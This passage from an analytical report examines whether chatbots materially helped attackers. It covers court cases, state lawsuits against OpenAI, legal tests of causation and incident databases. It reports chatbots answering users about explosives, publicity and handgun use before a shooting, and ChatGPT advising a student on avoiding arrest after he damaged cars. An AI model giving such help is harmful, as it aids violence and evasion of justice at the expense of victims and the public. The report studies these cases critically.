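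In the second bombing, on 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus's car bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing him and injuring four other people. Federal prosecutors accused another man, Daniel Park, of supplying Bartkus with explosive ingredients. According to their complaint against Park, records from an AI chat application showed that Bartkus had researched explosives in January, three days before Park came to stay with him. Park died in custody in June 2025, so no court tested this evidence either.

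A federal complaint is better evidence of AI use than a press briefing because an agent swears to the facts in it. This complaint also gives some evidence that the chatbot contributed, because Bartkus asked it about the kind of explosive that investigators believe he later used. But almost four months passed between the chat and the bombing. The men ran experiments in Bartkus's garage during Park's two-week visit, according to the complaint, and the FBI said Park had his own bomb recipe. Bartkus could have learned what he needed from Park, the experiments or the chatbot, and the complaint doesn't show how much he learned from each.

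Prosecutors had no reason to separate Park's help from the chatbot's. They were accusing Park of helping a terrorist, so they had to show what Park did, and the quality of the chatbot's answers made no difference to that charge. If anything, Park would have looked less important if the chatbot had played a large role.

### A data breach in Sydney and 17 cars in Missouri

Christopher Duff, of Sydney, has pleaded not guilty to four counts of accessing restricted data. Police say he took almost 9,000 sensitive documents from a New South Wales courts website in early 2025. Prosecutors allege that he used ChatGPT to write programs that downloaded documents in bulk, and later asked it for "coaching" on what to say to police, according to Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026).

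If the coaching came after the downloads, it can't have contributed to the breach, but the programs could have. If prosecutors prove that Duff ran code from ChatGPT against the website, they will have shown contribution more clearly than anyone has in the two bombings, because the chatbot's output would itself be the tool used in the breach.

They would still not have shown uplift. Downloading 9,000 documents by hand at one a minute would take 150 hours, and a program might do it in an afternoon. But the program would save that time whoever wrote it, and writing one like it is a common beginner's exercise with many free tutorials. As in the Kaikatsu Club case, the uplift depends on how well the suspect could already program. The published account doesn't cover Duff's programming ability, and the prosecution doesn't need to prove it.

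The dispute in court is mostly about what Duff knew. His barrister, Daniel McMahon, said there might be no dispute that Duff was responsible for some of the conduct, but suggested that prosecutors had to prove he knew he lacked authorisation and wasn't merely reckless. According to McMahon, Duff had asked ChatGPT whether what was done was unauthorised or a crime. Prosecutors can present that question as a sign of a guilty conscience, and the defence as a sign of honest doubt. Both arguments use the transcript as a record of Duff's thoughts, and neither side gains much by establishing how good the code was. In September 2026 the court adjourned the case for two weeks, ahead of what could be a longer hearing.

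Ryan Schaefer, a 20-year-old student, damaged 17 vehicles in a Missouri university car park in 2025 after leaving a party. About ten minutes after leaving the scene, he began an hour-long conversation with ChatGPT in which he confessed and asked how likely he was to be arrested, according to Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026). The conversation began after he had damaged the cars, so ChatGPT did not contribute to the damage.

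ChatGPT may have contributed to Schaefer's attempt to hide the crime. It first told him that what he had done was serious, then gave him advice on avoiding attention. But using it probably made him less likely to get away with the crime. He later gave police his phone and password, and they found a detailed confession that would not have existed if he hadn't messaged the chatbot. ChatGPT had warned him that messages could become evidence.

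Schaefer pleaded guilty to felony property damage, and a judge sentenced him to five years of probation and 200 hours of community service. His plea is strong evidence that he damaged the cars, but it provides no evidence that AI helped him. Someone searching court records for guilty pleas that mention ChatGPT would still find his case and could wrongly count it as one where AI helped. Researchers who collect terrorist plots from court papers have to avoid the same mistake.

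Some transcripts are evidence of a plan that the chatbot did not help with. In a Florida case, OpenAI contacted the FBI about Darren Zhou, who had repeatedly told ChatGPT how he planned to harm an ex-girlfriend. TechSpot reports that police treated the conversations as a sign that his threats were credible. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 to stalking and making electronic threats. A headline could truthfully connect ChatGPT to his crime, though the published account describes the chatbot only as something he confided in.

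### Tying a transcript to a person, a time and an act

Before a transcript can count as evidence, the side presenting it has to authenticate it, which means showing that it is what they claim. The standard in US federal courts is low. The judge asks only whether a reasonable juror could find the transcript genuine, and the jury then decides how much weight to give it. A technician can certify that a copy matches the original by comparing their hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if the file is altered. A matching hash shows that nobody changed the file after the first hash was taken, but not who typed the messages or whether the user deleted any before then.

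Investigators can connect the messages to a person through the account's email address, payment details and internet connection, or through the device on which they found the chat. What the user wrote often helps more. Schaefer's conversation was on his own phone, ChatGPT addressed him as Ryan, and he described returning to his apartment and what he was eating there. A stranger would have struggled to invent all of that within minutes of the crime. The account name alone would be much weaker evidence, since people share accounts, and Boko Haram's commanders reportedly typed questions on behalf of other fighters.

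Investigators can misread the times in chat logs because companies commonly store them in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is 11 hours behind Sydney in summer. Suppose someone in Sydney downloads files at 9 a.m. on a summer day and asks a chatbot at noon whether this was legal. The log gives the time of the question as 1 a.m. An investigator who forgets to convert it will place the question eight hours before the download instead of three hours after, so a worried afterthought will look like planning.

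Connecting the chat to the act usually takes evidence from outside the chat. In a case like Duff's, investigators can compare the code in the conversation with the code on the suspect's laptop, and compare what that code does with the website's records. A match is stronger evidence when the code is more unusual. Suppose the probability of a match is 0.9 if the suspect used the chatbot's program. If the code is a standard routine that he might have written the same way himself, with probability 0.3, the likelihood ratio is 3. If it includes a strange and pointless line that he would have written himself with probability 0.01, the ratio is 90.

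### What a partial transcript leaves out

The two sides in a case rarely quote a whole conversation. The proposed exhibits in Duff's case run to an estimated 10,000 pages or more, so the news will carry only a tiny part of them, and each side will select what suits it. US federal rules let a party demand that the court also consider other parts of a document when fairness requires it, but this doesn't protect people who read about the case.

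A summary of a chat log can understate or overstate the chatbot's help. Springfield police at first described ChatGPT's replies to Schaefer as tips about the potential outcome of getting caught. The 30-page log was worse for OpenAI, because it showed the chatbot repeatedly advising him on how he might get away with it. But a headline that quotes only "don't admit anything" leaves out the rebuke that came first. In the Las Vegas case, police stressed the user's questions, while OpenAI stressed the chatbot's warnings. An outsider needs the full exchange to judge either account.

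An excerpt can also hide how hard the user had to work. If someone got one harmful answer after 40 refusals, a lawyer can quote the answer and leave out the refusals. It may also omit a false story the user told, such as that he was writing a novel. Chatbots let users edit an earlier message and get a new reply, so a screenshot may show only the final version. Since 2024, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations, so an expert who types the same question into a new account may get a different answer.

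The most serious omission from court records, for judging uplift, is what the person did outside the chat. If his browser history shows that he had found the same answer on a website an hour earlier, the chatbot added almost nothing. If it shows three weeks of failed searches and then a chat that solved the problem, that is about the best evidence of uplift a single case can provide. Police often have both records because they come from the same phone, but a prosecutor using the chat to prove intent has little reason to present the comparison.

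### How the law defines a cause

When a plaintiff seeks compensation for an attack, a civil court has to consider what the chatbot changed, because the plaintiff normally has to show that the company's wrongful conduct caused the harm. Lawyers divide causation into separate tests.

| Legal test | What it asks | Closest of the four claims |
|---|---|---|
| "But for" causation | Would the harm have happened without the wrongful conduct? | Necessity |
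| Substantial factor | Did the conduct play more than a trivial part in producing the harm? | Contribution, if it was large enough |
| Foreseeability | Could a reasonable company have expected this kind of harm? | None, because it concerns what the company could have known |

The "but for" test resembles necessity but uses a different baseline. Courts ask what would have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct, with everything else unchanged. If a company's fault was releasing a chatbot with poor safeguards, they compare it with the same chatbot with better safeguards, not with a world without chatbots. If an attacker refused by the safer chatbot would have used a search engine and done the same harm, the poor safeguards were not a "but for" cause.

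The baseline changes again if the company's fault was failing to alert the police. Suppose a would-be killer describes his plan in detail to a chatbot, which tells him nothing he didn't know, and the company does nothing. Uplift is zero, but the killing might not have happened if the company had reported him, so its failure to report him could be a "but for" cause. The legal question therefore differs from the one that uplift trials answer.

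Courts developed the substantial-factor test partly for cases with more than one sufficient cause. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire passes the "but for" test, but it would be absurd to say that nothing caused the damage. A chatbot and an accomplice who gave a bomber the same instructions would present a similar problem. Under the substantial-factor test, however, a plaintiff may still have to prove necessity. Under Florida's standard civil jury instructions, negligence is a legal cause if it contributes substantially to the harm, so that "but for the negligence" the harm would not have occurred. A separate instruction for several causes acting together emphasizes substantial contribution.

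Foreseeability limits both tests. A limit is needed because almost any event has countless "but for" causes, including, for an attack, the attacker's birth. Foreseeability matters most when a third person commits a crime, since courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation between a company's carelessness and the harm, unless the company should have expected the crime. Prompt tests can help show what a company should have expected. If it has read ten reports of its chatbot helping testers plan shootings, it will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen a real user trying the same thing.

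### How sure a court has to be

A criminal conviction requires proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The law gives no percentage, but many people think of something like 90% or higher. In most civil cases the plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, so 51% is enough. Florida requires "clear and convincing" evidence, an intermediate standard, for punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant.

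A high standard of proof helps only with the question the court decided. Schaefer's conviction established his guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but the court did not decide what role the chatbot played. If a civil jury found that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in an attack, it would be applying a much lower standard, but we would learn far more about AI from its verdict.

The civil standard can be compared with the results of an uplift trial. Suppose AI raises attackers' chance of success from 10% to 15%, and never causes anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded. Out of every 15 successes, 10 would have happened anyway, so the probability that AI made the difference in any one of them is 5/15, or 33%. A victim with no other evidence would lose, although AI had caused a third of the attacks. In general:

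probability that AI made the difference = (success rate with AI − success rate without it) ÷ success rate with AI

The estimated probability that an attack succeeded because of AI passes 50% only when AI more than doubles the success rate. Some US courts have used the same doubling rule in cases about drugs and chemicals. To reach 90%, AI would have to multiply the success rate by ten. Evidence about the particular attacker, such as his skills and search history, can raise or lower the figure substantially.

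A plaintiff can win without showing that the whole story is more likely true than not. Suppose the jury thinks it 70% likely that the company was careless and 60% likely that the carelessness caused the harm. Both pass 50%, so the plaintiff wins. But if the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 42%.

### Florida's lawsuit

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The suit's ten counts cover much besides violence. The state accuses ChatGPT of aiding and abetting mass shooters, but none of the counts is for aiding and abetting, which in criminal law generally requires an intention to help.

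The main example is the shooting at Florida State University (FSU) on 17 April 2025, which killed two people and injured six. Florida alleges that Phoenix Ikner, the student charged with the murders, asked ChatGPT what publicity a shooting would attract, when the student union was busy and, minutes before the attack, how his handgun worked. Prosecutors have reviewed his chat logs, so the evidence that he used ChatGPT is strong. They also opened a separate criminal investigation into OpenAI, which was continuing on 1 June, according to a press release from the Florida Attorney General.

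Some answers in a chat log contribute more to the harm than others. Ikner asked about the handgun minutes before he allegedly fired it, so he may well have relied on the reply. The quoted answer about the student union is weaker evidence, because the shooting happened on a different day of the week from the one it gave. The full log may include an answer that matches the shooting better.

Uplift is harder to establish for the handgun. The instructions for a common pistol are in its manual and in many videos. The local sheriff also said after the shooting that Ikner had taken part in training programmes run by the sheriff's office, so he may have known the answer already. The state's best argument may be that the conversation as a whole encouraged him. A search engine would have returned facts one at a time, whereas the chatbot allegedly discussed shootings, extremists and publicity with him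 at length. Any such encouragement would go beyond what the manual offered, but nobody can measure it from quotations.

The complaint adds less evidence than its length suggests. Florida's lawyers state that, apart from OpenAI's own public statements, they make their allegations "upon information and belief", meaning they believe them but don't claim first-hand knowledge. Most of the quotations from Ikner's chats cite another lawsuit, by one victim's widow, so the two complaints count as one source for those exchanges.

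Florida's other examples also differ in what they could show. For a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the lawyers write only that it followed extensive conversations with ChatGPT, which gives the order of events but no link between them. For the killing of two University of South Florida students in 2026, they allege that the suspect plotted with ChatGPT, but the topics they list are mostly about getting rid of evidence, and they give no dates. As in the Missouri case, we would need the dates to tell whether the chatbot could have contributed to the killings or only to hiding them. An exchange about choosing a rifle is a prompt test, since its footnote shows that it came from a journalist who was simulating the planning of a shooting.

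In two other cases Florida alleges that ChatGPT reinforced or accompanied the delusions of men who then killed relatives. Uplift in the usual sense hardly applies, since nobody suggests that the men needed technical help. The question is whether they would have become violent without the conversations, and a psychiatrist who knew their history could tell us more about that than we could learn from any experiment with volunteers.

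Florida could win on some counts without proving that ChatGPT helped any killer. Under the state's consumer protection law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to that consumer's detriment. Florida could therefore win by showing that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safer than it was, and could collect up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. But in the negligence counts, Florida alleges that OpenAI's carelessness was "the proximate cause and a substantial factor" in the harm, and it would have to support that claim with evidence about particular cases.

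OpenAI has denied responsibility for the FSU shooting and says ChatGPT only provided factual information, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026). In one of the private federal lawsuits over the shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. It has also asked the court to dismiss three of these suits, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

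If ChatGPT isn't a product, the rules on defective products don't apply, however much it helped. The point about factual information is partly a claim about the baseline. It fits some answers better than others, because an assessment of what attracts publicity is closer to advice than to a fact. These arguments are all compatible with Ikner having used ChatGPT. The widow has told the court that constitutional free speech protections can't shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

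The argument over foreseeability depends on how specific the company's knowledge has to be. OpenAI could hardly have predicted this shooting by this student, but it could easily have predicted that some user would ask for help with a shooting. Zhou's case shows that OpenAI can sometimes recognise a dangerous user and alert the authorities, but he had described his plans repeatedly. Someone who asks how a pistol works is nearly always harmless. If one in a million such people were planning a murder, reporting them all would overwhelm the police with false alarms. A company might reasonably be expected to notice when the same account asks about crowds, notoriety and a gun, so the complete log matters more than any single answer.

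On 28 September, Florida asked the court for an emergency order before any trial (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*). The order would stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. A judge could grant or refuse it without deciding whether ChatGPT helped any particular killer.

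### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege, among much else, that ChatGPT has helped users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. Like Florida, they rely on consumer protection laws. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

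The eight lawsuits aren't independent evidence that ChatGPT helps killers, because the states coordinated them. The number of suits is better evidence that attorneys general think they can win, but it isn't conclusive, because most attorneys general are elected and a suit against an unpopular technology brings attention even if it fails. A private law firm, Keller Postman, is also working on Florida's case. Plaintiffs have good reason to describe the chatbot as the cause of an attack, since OpenAI has far more money than the attacker.

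Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states argue the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately. The states could prove the claim about testing from OpenAI's internal documents, even if no attack had happened. OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading" protections for different age groups, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. This reply is mainly about children and does little to answer the allegation that ChatGPT helped adults plan violence.

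Fortune also notes that all of the allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The timing matters much more for an order governing future conduct, where a judge will want to know how the current product behaves, than for damages, which depend on the version the attacker used. A new safeguard could help the plaintiffs show that a safer design was possible, though US courts restrict the use of later improvements as proof of earlier fault.

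Lawsuits this large seldom reach trial within months, and the states' allegations about violence are still unproven. If the cases reach the exchange of evidence, the states can demand complete chat logs from OpenAI, including refusals and any internal alerts. OpenAI can in turn seek the attackers' search histories and ask what they already knew. It has a strong incentive to do so, because evidence that an attacker had the same help elsewhere reduces its liability. Criminal prosecutors rarely need to compare a chatbot's help with what the attacker had from other sources, so that comparison may first happen in civil court.

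## Incident databases: counting plots that involved AI

A court file covers only one defendant, so researchers who want to know whether attackers are using chatbots more often collect many cases and count them. Thomas Renard and two colleagues at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published such a count on 28 October 2026, in *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*. They looked for plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in which generative AI played an operational part. They left out propaganda, which many extremists also use AI to make. Their list is short as a result, but more useful, because we would learn very little about attacks from a list that included every AI-made poster.

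The opening example is a teenager whom police in Montreal arrested in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police also allege that the teenager used AI, possibly to plan the attack, but the details are still secret. The case does not yet show that AI helped, and even its use is only alleged.

The article gives two totals. ICCT first says it has identified "at least eleven" "terrorist and extremist" plots involving generative AI, then two sentences later introduces an analysis of twelve "violent" plots involving AI chatbots. The introduction doesn't explain the difference. Chatbots are one kind of generative AI, so limiting the second list to them should not make it longer. ICCT may have added a late case, such as the Montreal arrest, and updated only one of the numbers. The twelfth plot could also be violent without being clearly terrorist or extremist. "At least eleven"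 is consistent with twelve in any case, and the difference matters only because, with so few cases, a single decision about what to include changes the total by 9%.

The same sentences also change how they describe AI's role, which matters more. The eleven plots are ones "involving the use of" AI, while the twelve were "supported by" chatbots. "Supported by" is the stronger claim because it means that the chatbots contributed to the plots, not only that plotters used them. ICCT also writes that AI is quickly becoming "a key feature in terrorist activities". Eleven or twelve plots across two continents in about 20 months are good evidence that some plotters consult chatbots, but they aren't enough by themselves to show that AI has become a key feature of terrorism.

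### Two other lists

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, the charity that tested 27 models with terrorist prompts, gave larger totals from its own incident tracker. Its director, Adam Hadley, wrote in CTC Sentinel (2026) that the tracker had more than 30 cases in which AI "served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack", linked to more than 70 deaths. According to the charity's press release, these are public cases and include mass violence as well as terrorism.

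Clara Broekaert and Lucas Webber (2025) built a third list, of plots and attacks in 2025 in which the perpetrators used AI for planning. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* describes three uses: learning (about explosives or avoiding detection, for example), making pictures of the planned attack, and refining tactics in conversation. Broekaert and Webber say they want to understand the benefits of AI "as perceived by perpetrators". That limit is sensible because a plotter's chats can show what he hoped to gain much better than what he gained.

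| List | What counts | Where and when | Size or trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT | Plots in which generative AI had an operational role | Europe and North America, since the start of 2025 | Eleven or twelve plots |
| Tech Against Terrorism | Terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence with AI as an "operational assistant" | Worldwide, up to July 2026 | More than 30 cases, more than 70 deaths |
| Broekaert and Webber | Plots and attacks with AI used for planning | 2025 | A "notable rise" |

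The lists behind the first two rows have different rules, so a difference between their counts isn't evidence of growth or disagreement. For example, in May 2025 a 16-year-old boy stabbed three fellow pupils at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, after writing a manifesto with ChatGPT's help, according to the German broadcaster DW. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) quotes him as wanting to do something "significant" and "exciting", and reports that he gave no political motive. A list of mass violence could include this case even if a list of terrorism left it out. A strict editor might exclude it from either list, reasoning that a manifesto explains an attack but doesn't help anyone carry it out.

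This also makes it hard to say what share of plots involve AI. The obvious denominator for Europe is the total in *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), from the EU's police agency, Europol, which counts 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, including failed and foiled ones. But none of the 45 were in Finland, according to the country table published by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Anyone who divided a list of AI cases that included the Pirkkala stabbing by Europol's total would count the stabbing in the numerator but not in the denominator.

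### What "linked to 70 deaths" means

The tracker's figure of more than 70 deaths is the number of people who died in cases where AI had some role, not the number who died because of AI. To work out the second number, someone would have to estimate for each attack how many people would have died without the model.

The charity based its warning partly on the explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the blast. Even if the report is right, it doesn't show whether the cell built the bomb from what ChatGPT wrote. Indian investigators identified the driver of the car as a doctor, who could presumably have found and understood a chemistry text without a chatbot.

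Two American cases are weaker still. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) includes the New Year's Day attack in New Orleans, where a man drove a truck into a crowd and killed 14 people. Broekaert and Clarke's essay on the Islamic State and technology describes how he scouted the area with smart glasses. The glasses are the AI connection, but he could have recorded the same streets with a phone.

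The Algemeiner also quotes the study's claim that a man accused of starting a California fire that killed 12 people had used ChatGPT "to plan the arson". The federal complaint against him instead alleges that he asked ChatGPT for a picture of a burning forest months before the fire, and asked on the night of the fire whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start one. Neither request would be much help in starting a fire. Nor did a chatbot plan the fire's return a week later. Prosecutors say firefighters put out the original blaze, but it smouldered underground until the wind revived it.

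Together the truck and the fire account for 26 deaths. If a tracker that counted 70 deaths included both, more than a third of its total would come from two cases in which AI probably changed nothing. A few large attacks dominate death tolls, so the total depends heavily on whether those attacks belong on the list.

Suppose a list has three attacks. The first killed 14 people and would have killed 14 without AI. The second killed one person, and the attacker would have failed without a chatbot's advice. The third killed five people, but would have killed eight if the attacker hadn't followed a chatbot's bad instructions. The list would show 20 deaths "linked to" AI, but AI changed the number of deaths by 0 + 1 − 3 = −2.

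Europol counted six deaths from terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025, whether or not AI was involved. Most of the deaths in the tracker must therefore have happened outside the EU, in another year, or in violence that Europol doesn't count as terrorism.

### How the AI Incident Database admits and words an entry

The AI Incident Database covers every kind of harm from AI, including car crashes and false legal citations. Its published guide, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), lists five things for editors to check: whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or nearly harm, and whether at least one source supports the essentials.

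For the third question, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened "in substantially the same way" without the AI system. An attack that AI only made faster or larger would meet this test, so it is looser than a test of necessity. Applied strictly, it would still exclude many of the plots in this field. The Pirkkala stabbing, for example, would probably have gone much the same way if the boy had written his own manifesto. But editors have to answer from news reports, which seldom describe what else an attacker could have used, so an entry shows only that an editor thought the test was met.

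Under the rule on near misses, a plot that a chatbot helped along can count if police stop it, but a plot stopped by the chatbot's own safeguards normally doesn't. This is reasonable for a catalogue of harm, but it means nobody can use the database to work out how often safeguards succeed.

Editors write "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" when a claim comes from a source or a pending lawsuit and no court or regulator has confirmed it. They keep the word after a settlement in which the company admits nothing, and drop it when a court or regulator makes a formal finding. The words therefore show whether a claim has been formally confirmed, not how likely it is to be true. A sworn complaint that quotes a full chat log gets the same "allegedly" as one with much less evidence. "Reportedly" would be the right word for the database's account of the ISWAP motorcycle jump, which depends on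 a former commander's memory, but also for a story that ten witnesses had confirmed to a newspaper.

Some of the cautious wording tells a reader nothing about the particular case. Every entry has fields for the "alleged" developer and "alleged" deployer of the system, even if both have admitted their part. The wording can also be too confident after a conviction, when an editor may state the bombing as fact although the court never considered whether AI contributed to it. Atherton and McGregor anticipate this and tell editors to stay cautious about disputed causes even when a company has admitted the event itself.

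The OECD's incident monitor handles similar material very differently. Its entry *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026) describes AI as "directly facilitating terrorist activities and resulting in deaths and material damage". A label marks the text as AI-generated, and a notice says it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. A journalist who quotes the sentence as an OECD finding would be giving the OECD's authority to an AI-generated summary of press coverage.

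### One source, many reports

The AI Incident Database separates incidents from the reports that describe them, such as news stories. In 2024 it had over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), so counting reports instead of incidents would have overstated the number of events about fourfold.

Counting incidents is safer, but it can still lead to double counting. Atherton and McGregor allow one entry for a whole campaign and another for a single attack within it, if both are useful to people searching the database. A group that used chatbots over several years could then appear once for the campaign and again for one of its attacks.

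Outside the database, nobody distinguishes reports from the events they describe. Tech Against Terrorism's total of more than 30 cases appeared in its press release and then in Hadley's article. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation, reproduced part of the press release, and WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026) shared the article with people who protect American water systems. Broekaert and Webber's survey first appeared on the website Militant Wire, and *Small Wars Journal* republished its opening in December 2025. The journal described the survey again the following August, alongside Juelich's interviews with former Boko Haram fighters. A DW article covered the charity's test and Juelich's interviews and quoted Broekaert and Webber. The Inquirer reprinted it with those quotations.

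These amount to two counts of AI plots, although a reader who came across all of them could believe that many organisations had counted and reached the same conclusion. The two counts aren't independent. Webber is both a senior analyst at Tech Against Terrorism and the editor of Militant Wire, so the two lists probably share cases, and may share judgements about what belongs on them.

Databases copy from each other too. MIT's *Incident view* shows how severe each AI incident was and what may have caused it. It produces both by running a language model over the AI Incident Database's reports. If a report in the database is wrong, MIT's version will repeat the error and give the incident a severity score.

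Retelling can also change a result. ICCT writes that a third of the 27 models in the charity's test gave helpful responses, but the charity had reported that a third of all *responses* were helpful. The share of models was higher. Hadley says that more than half of them (15 of 27) gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what is publicly available online, and those weapons were only one group of topics.

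Sceptical claims spread in the same way. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a May 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center, found limited evidence that AI significantly improves what terrorists can do. CSIS quoted its line about "speculative worst-case scenarios" two months later to support a similar conclusion, and Hadley summarised the argument in the same month, so the three publications contain only one review of the evidence.

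### Sixty phones out of a hundred

Even a list that included every plot exactly once would have a base-rate problem. Suppose that 60% of people of a plotter's age use chatbots. If police arrest 100 plotters who are typical of their age group, about 60 will have chatbot conversations on their phones, even if AI helped none of them. Similarly, a list of plots "involving" search engines would include nearly every plot of the past 20 years, so it wouldn't show whether search engines had helped.

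Finding chatbot conversations on a plotter's phone is therefore weak evidence that AI helped. If all plotters who got help from AI have such conversations on their phones, and so do 60% of plotters who didn't, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. An analyst who initially put the chance that AI had helped at 20% should raise it to about 29%.

The lists usually include a plot only if the plotter used AI for it, so having a chatbot app on a phone isn't enough. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because people who ask a chatbot about homework, recipes and their health will often ask it about whatever else is on their mind. Suppose that 60 of 100 plotters use chatbots, and half of those mention the plot to one. That would produce 30 cases of operational-looking use, even if AI made no difference to any of the plots.

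The same arithmetic can make the count rise steeply. Suppose there are 100 plots every year and AI helps with none of them. In the first year, 20% of plotters use chatbots, half of those ask about the plot, and police find the chats in 30% of those cases. The list for that year has three plots. A few years later, 60% of plotters use chatbots, half of those still ask about the plot, and police have learned where to look and find the chats in 80% of cases. The list now has 24 plots, eight times as many, although the number of plots hasn't changed and AI still hasn't helped with any.

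Broekaert and Webber may well be right that more plotters are using AI, but we would expect that rise from the spread of chatbots alone. It is evidence of greater danger only if the attacks have changed too.

So far the official figures show no such change. In the EU, attacks fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025. Attackers completed 34 of the 58 (59%) and about half of the 45. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026), a separate ICCT study of 41 official reports from 23 EU countries, found the threat "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed". Two of its authors also worked on ICCT's list of AI plots.

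This is a useful check on alarming headlines, but it has limits. Most of the 41 reports came out in 2025, so they largely describe a time before the plots on ICCT's list. If AI had made a tenth of plotters somewhat more capable, the effect would be far too small to see in a total of 45 attacks, which can change by more than that depending on how well the police do in a single year.

### A comparison that would tell us something

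A more informative approach is to compare plotters who used AI with plotters who didn't, and see whether a larger share of the AI users completed their attacks or built bombs that worked. It would be best to compare only plots that need technical skill. Europol reports that most attacks in 2025 involved lone actors or small cells using mostly simple methods. A chatbot can do little to help someone carry out a stabbing, so including stabbings would dilute any effect on bomb-making.

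Researchers would also need more cases than any of these lists contains. If 6 of 12 AI plots succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 21% to 79%. Even 100 plots could be too few. If 20 of 40 plots with AI succeeded and 24 of 60 without it did, the success rates would differ by 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −10 to +30.

The harder problem is that police don't look equally hard for AI use in every case. After a deadly attack, they search every device, and reporters read every court document. A plot that police stop early may get only a paragraph in a local newspaper. Suppose attackers used chatbots in 60 of 100 completed attacks and 60 of 100 foiled ones, so AI made no difference to whether attacks succeeded. If investigators find the chats in 50 of the completed cases but only 20 of the foiled ones, AI will appear to have helped attacks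 succeed.

| | Completed | Foiled | Share completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as involving AI | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| All other plots | 50 | 80 | 38% |

AI would appear to nearly double the success rate, but the whole effect would come from how investigators spend their time. The bias can also make AI seem to reduce success. If AI companies report suspicious users to the police, plotters who use chatbots will be caught more often. That result would be partly real, since using a chatbot would increase a plotter's risk of being caught.

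Plotters' skill may be easier to compare than their success. Bomb-disposal experts could grade devices from old and new cases without knowing which plotters had used AI, and researchers could match the plotters by age, education and military training. If untrained plotters with chatbots were building working devices that untrained plotters had almost never managed before, that would be good evidence of uplift. In September 2025, David Wells looked for something like this in an article for GNET, an academic network that studies extremists' use of technology. He found no public case in which AI had provided a capability that would have been difficult to get by other means. But he had few cases to go on, and it was unclear whether at least two of the three he discussed were terrorism. His finding is also more than a year old, and the models have improved a great deal since.

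### Who is missing from the lists

Careless plotters are easier to find than careful ones. Someone who types his plan into a commercial chatbot under his own name and leaves the conversation on his phone is much more likely to appear in an incident database than someone who runs a downloaded model on a laptop and then wipes it. Careless plotters are probably also worse at making bombs, so the databases may understate how much AI helps competent attackers.

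Other cases are missing for legal reasons. Intelligence services keep some plots secret, and courts often restrict what the public can learn about children. About a third of the people arrested for terrorism in the EU in 2025 were under 18, according to Cook, and one would expect this age group to use chatbots the most. Hadley calls arrests and prosecutions a "lagging indicator", because they reflect what people did months or years earlier and include only cases that led to a charge. He expects today's count to "look quaint soon enough". He may be right, but because of the lag, part of any future rise will come from old cases reaching court.

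Press coverage inflates counts of plots that involved AI. A stabbing that would otherwise be local news can be reported around the world if the attacker planned it with ChatGPT, so reporters have a reason to mention a chatbot even if it hardly mattered. They have much less reason to report that police searched a suspect's phone and found no sign of AI use. Atherton and McGregor warn that their own database is likely to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language stories. A plotter who used ChatGPT in Ohio is therefore easier to find than one who used a Chinese model in Mali.

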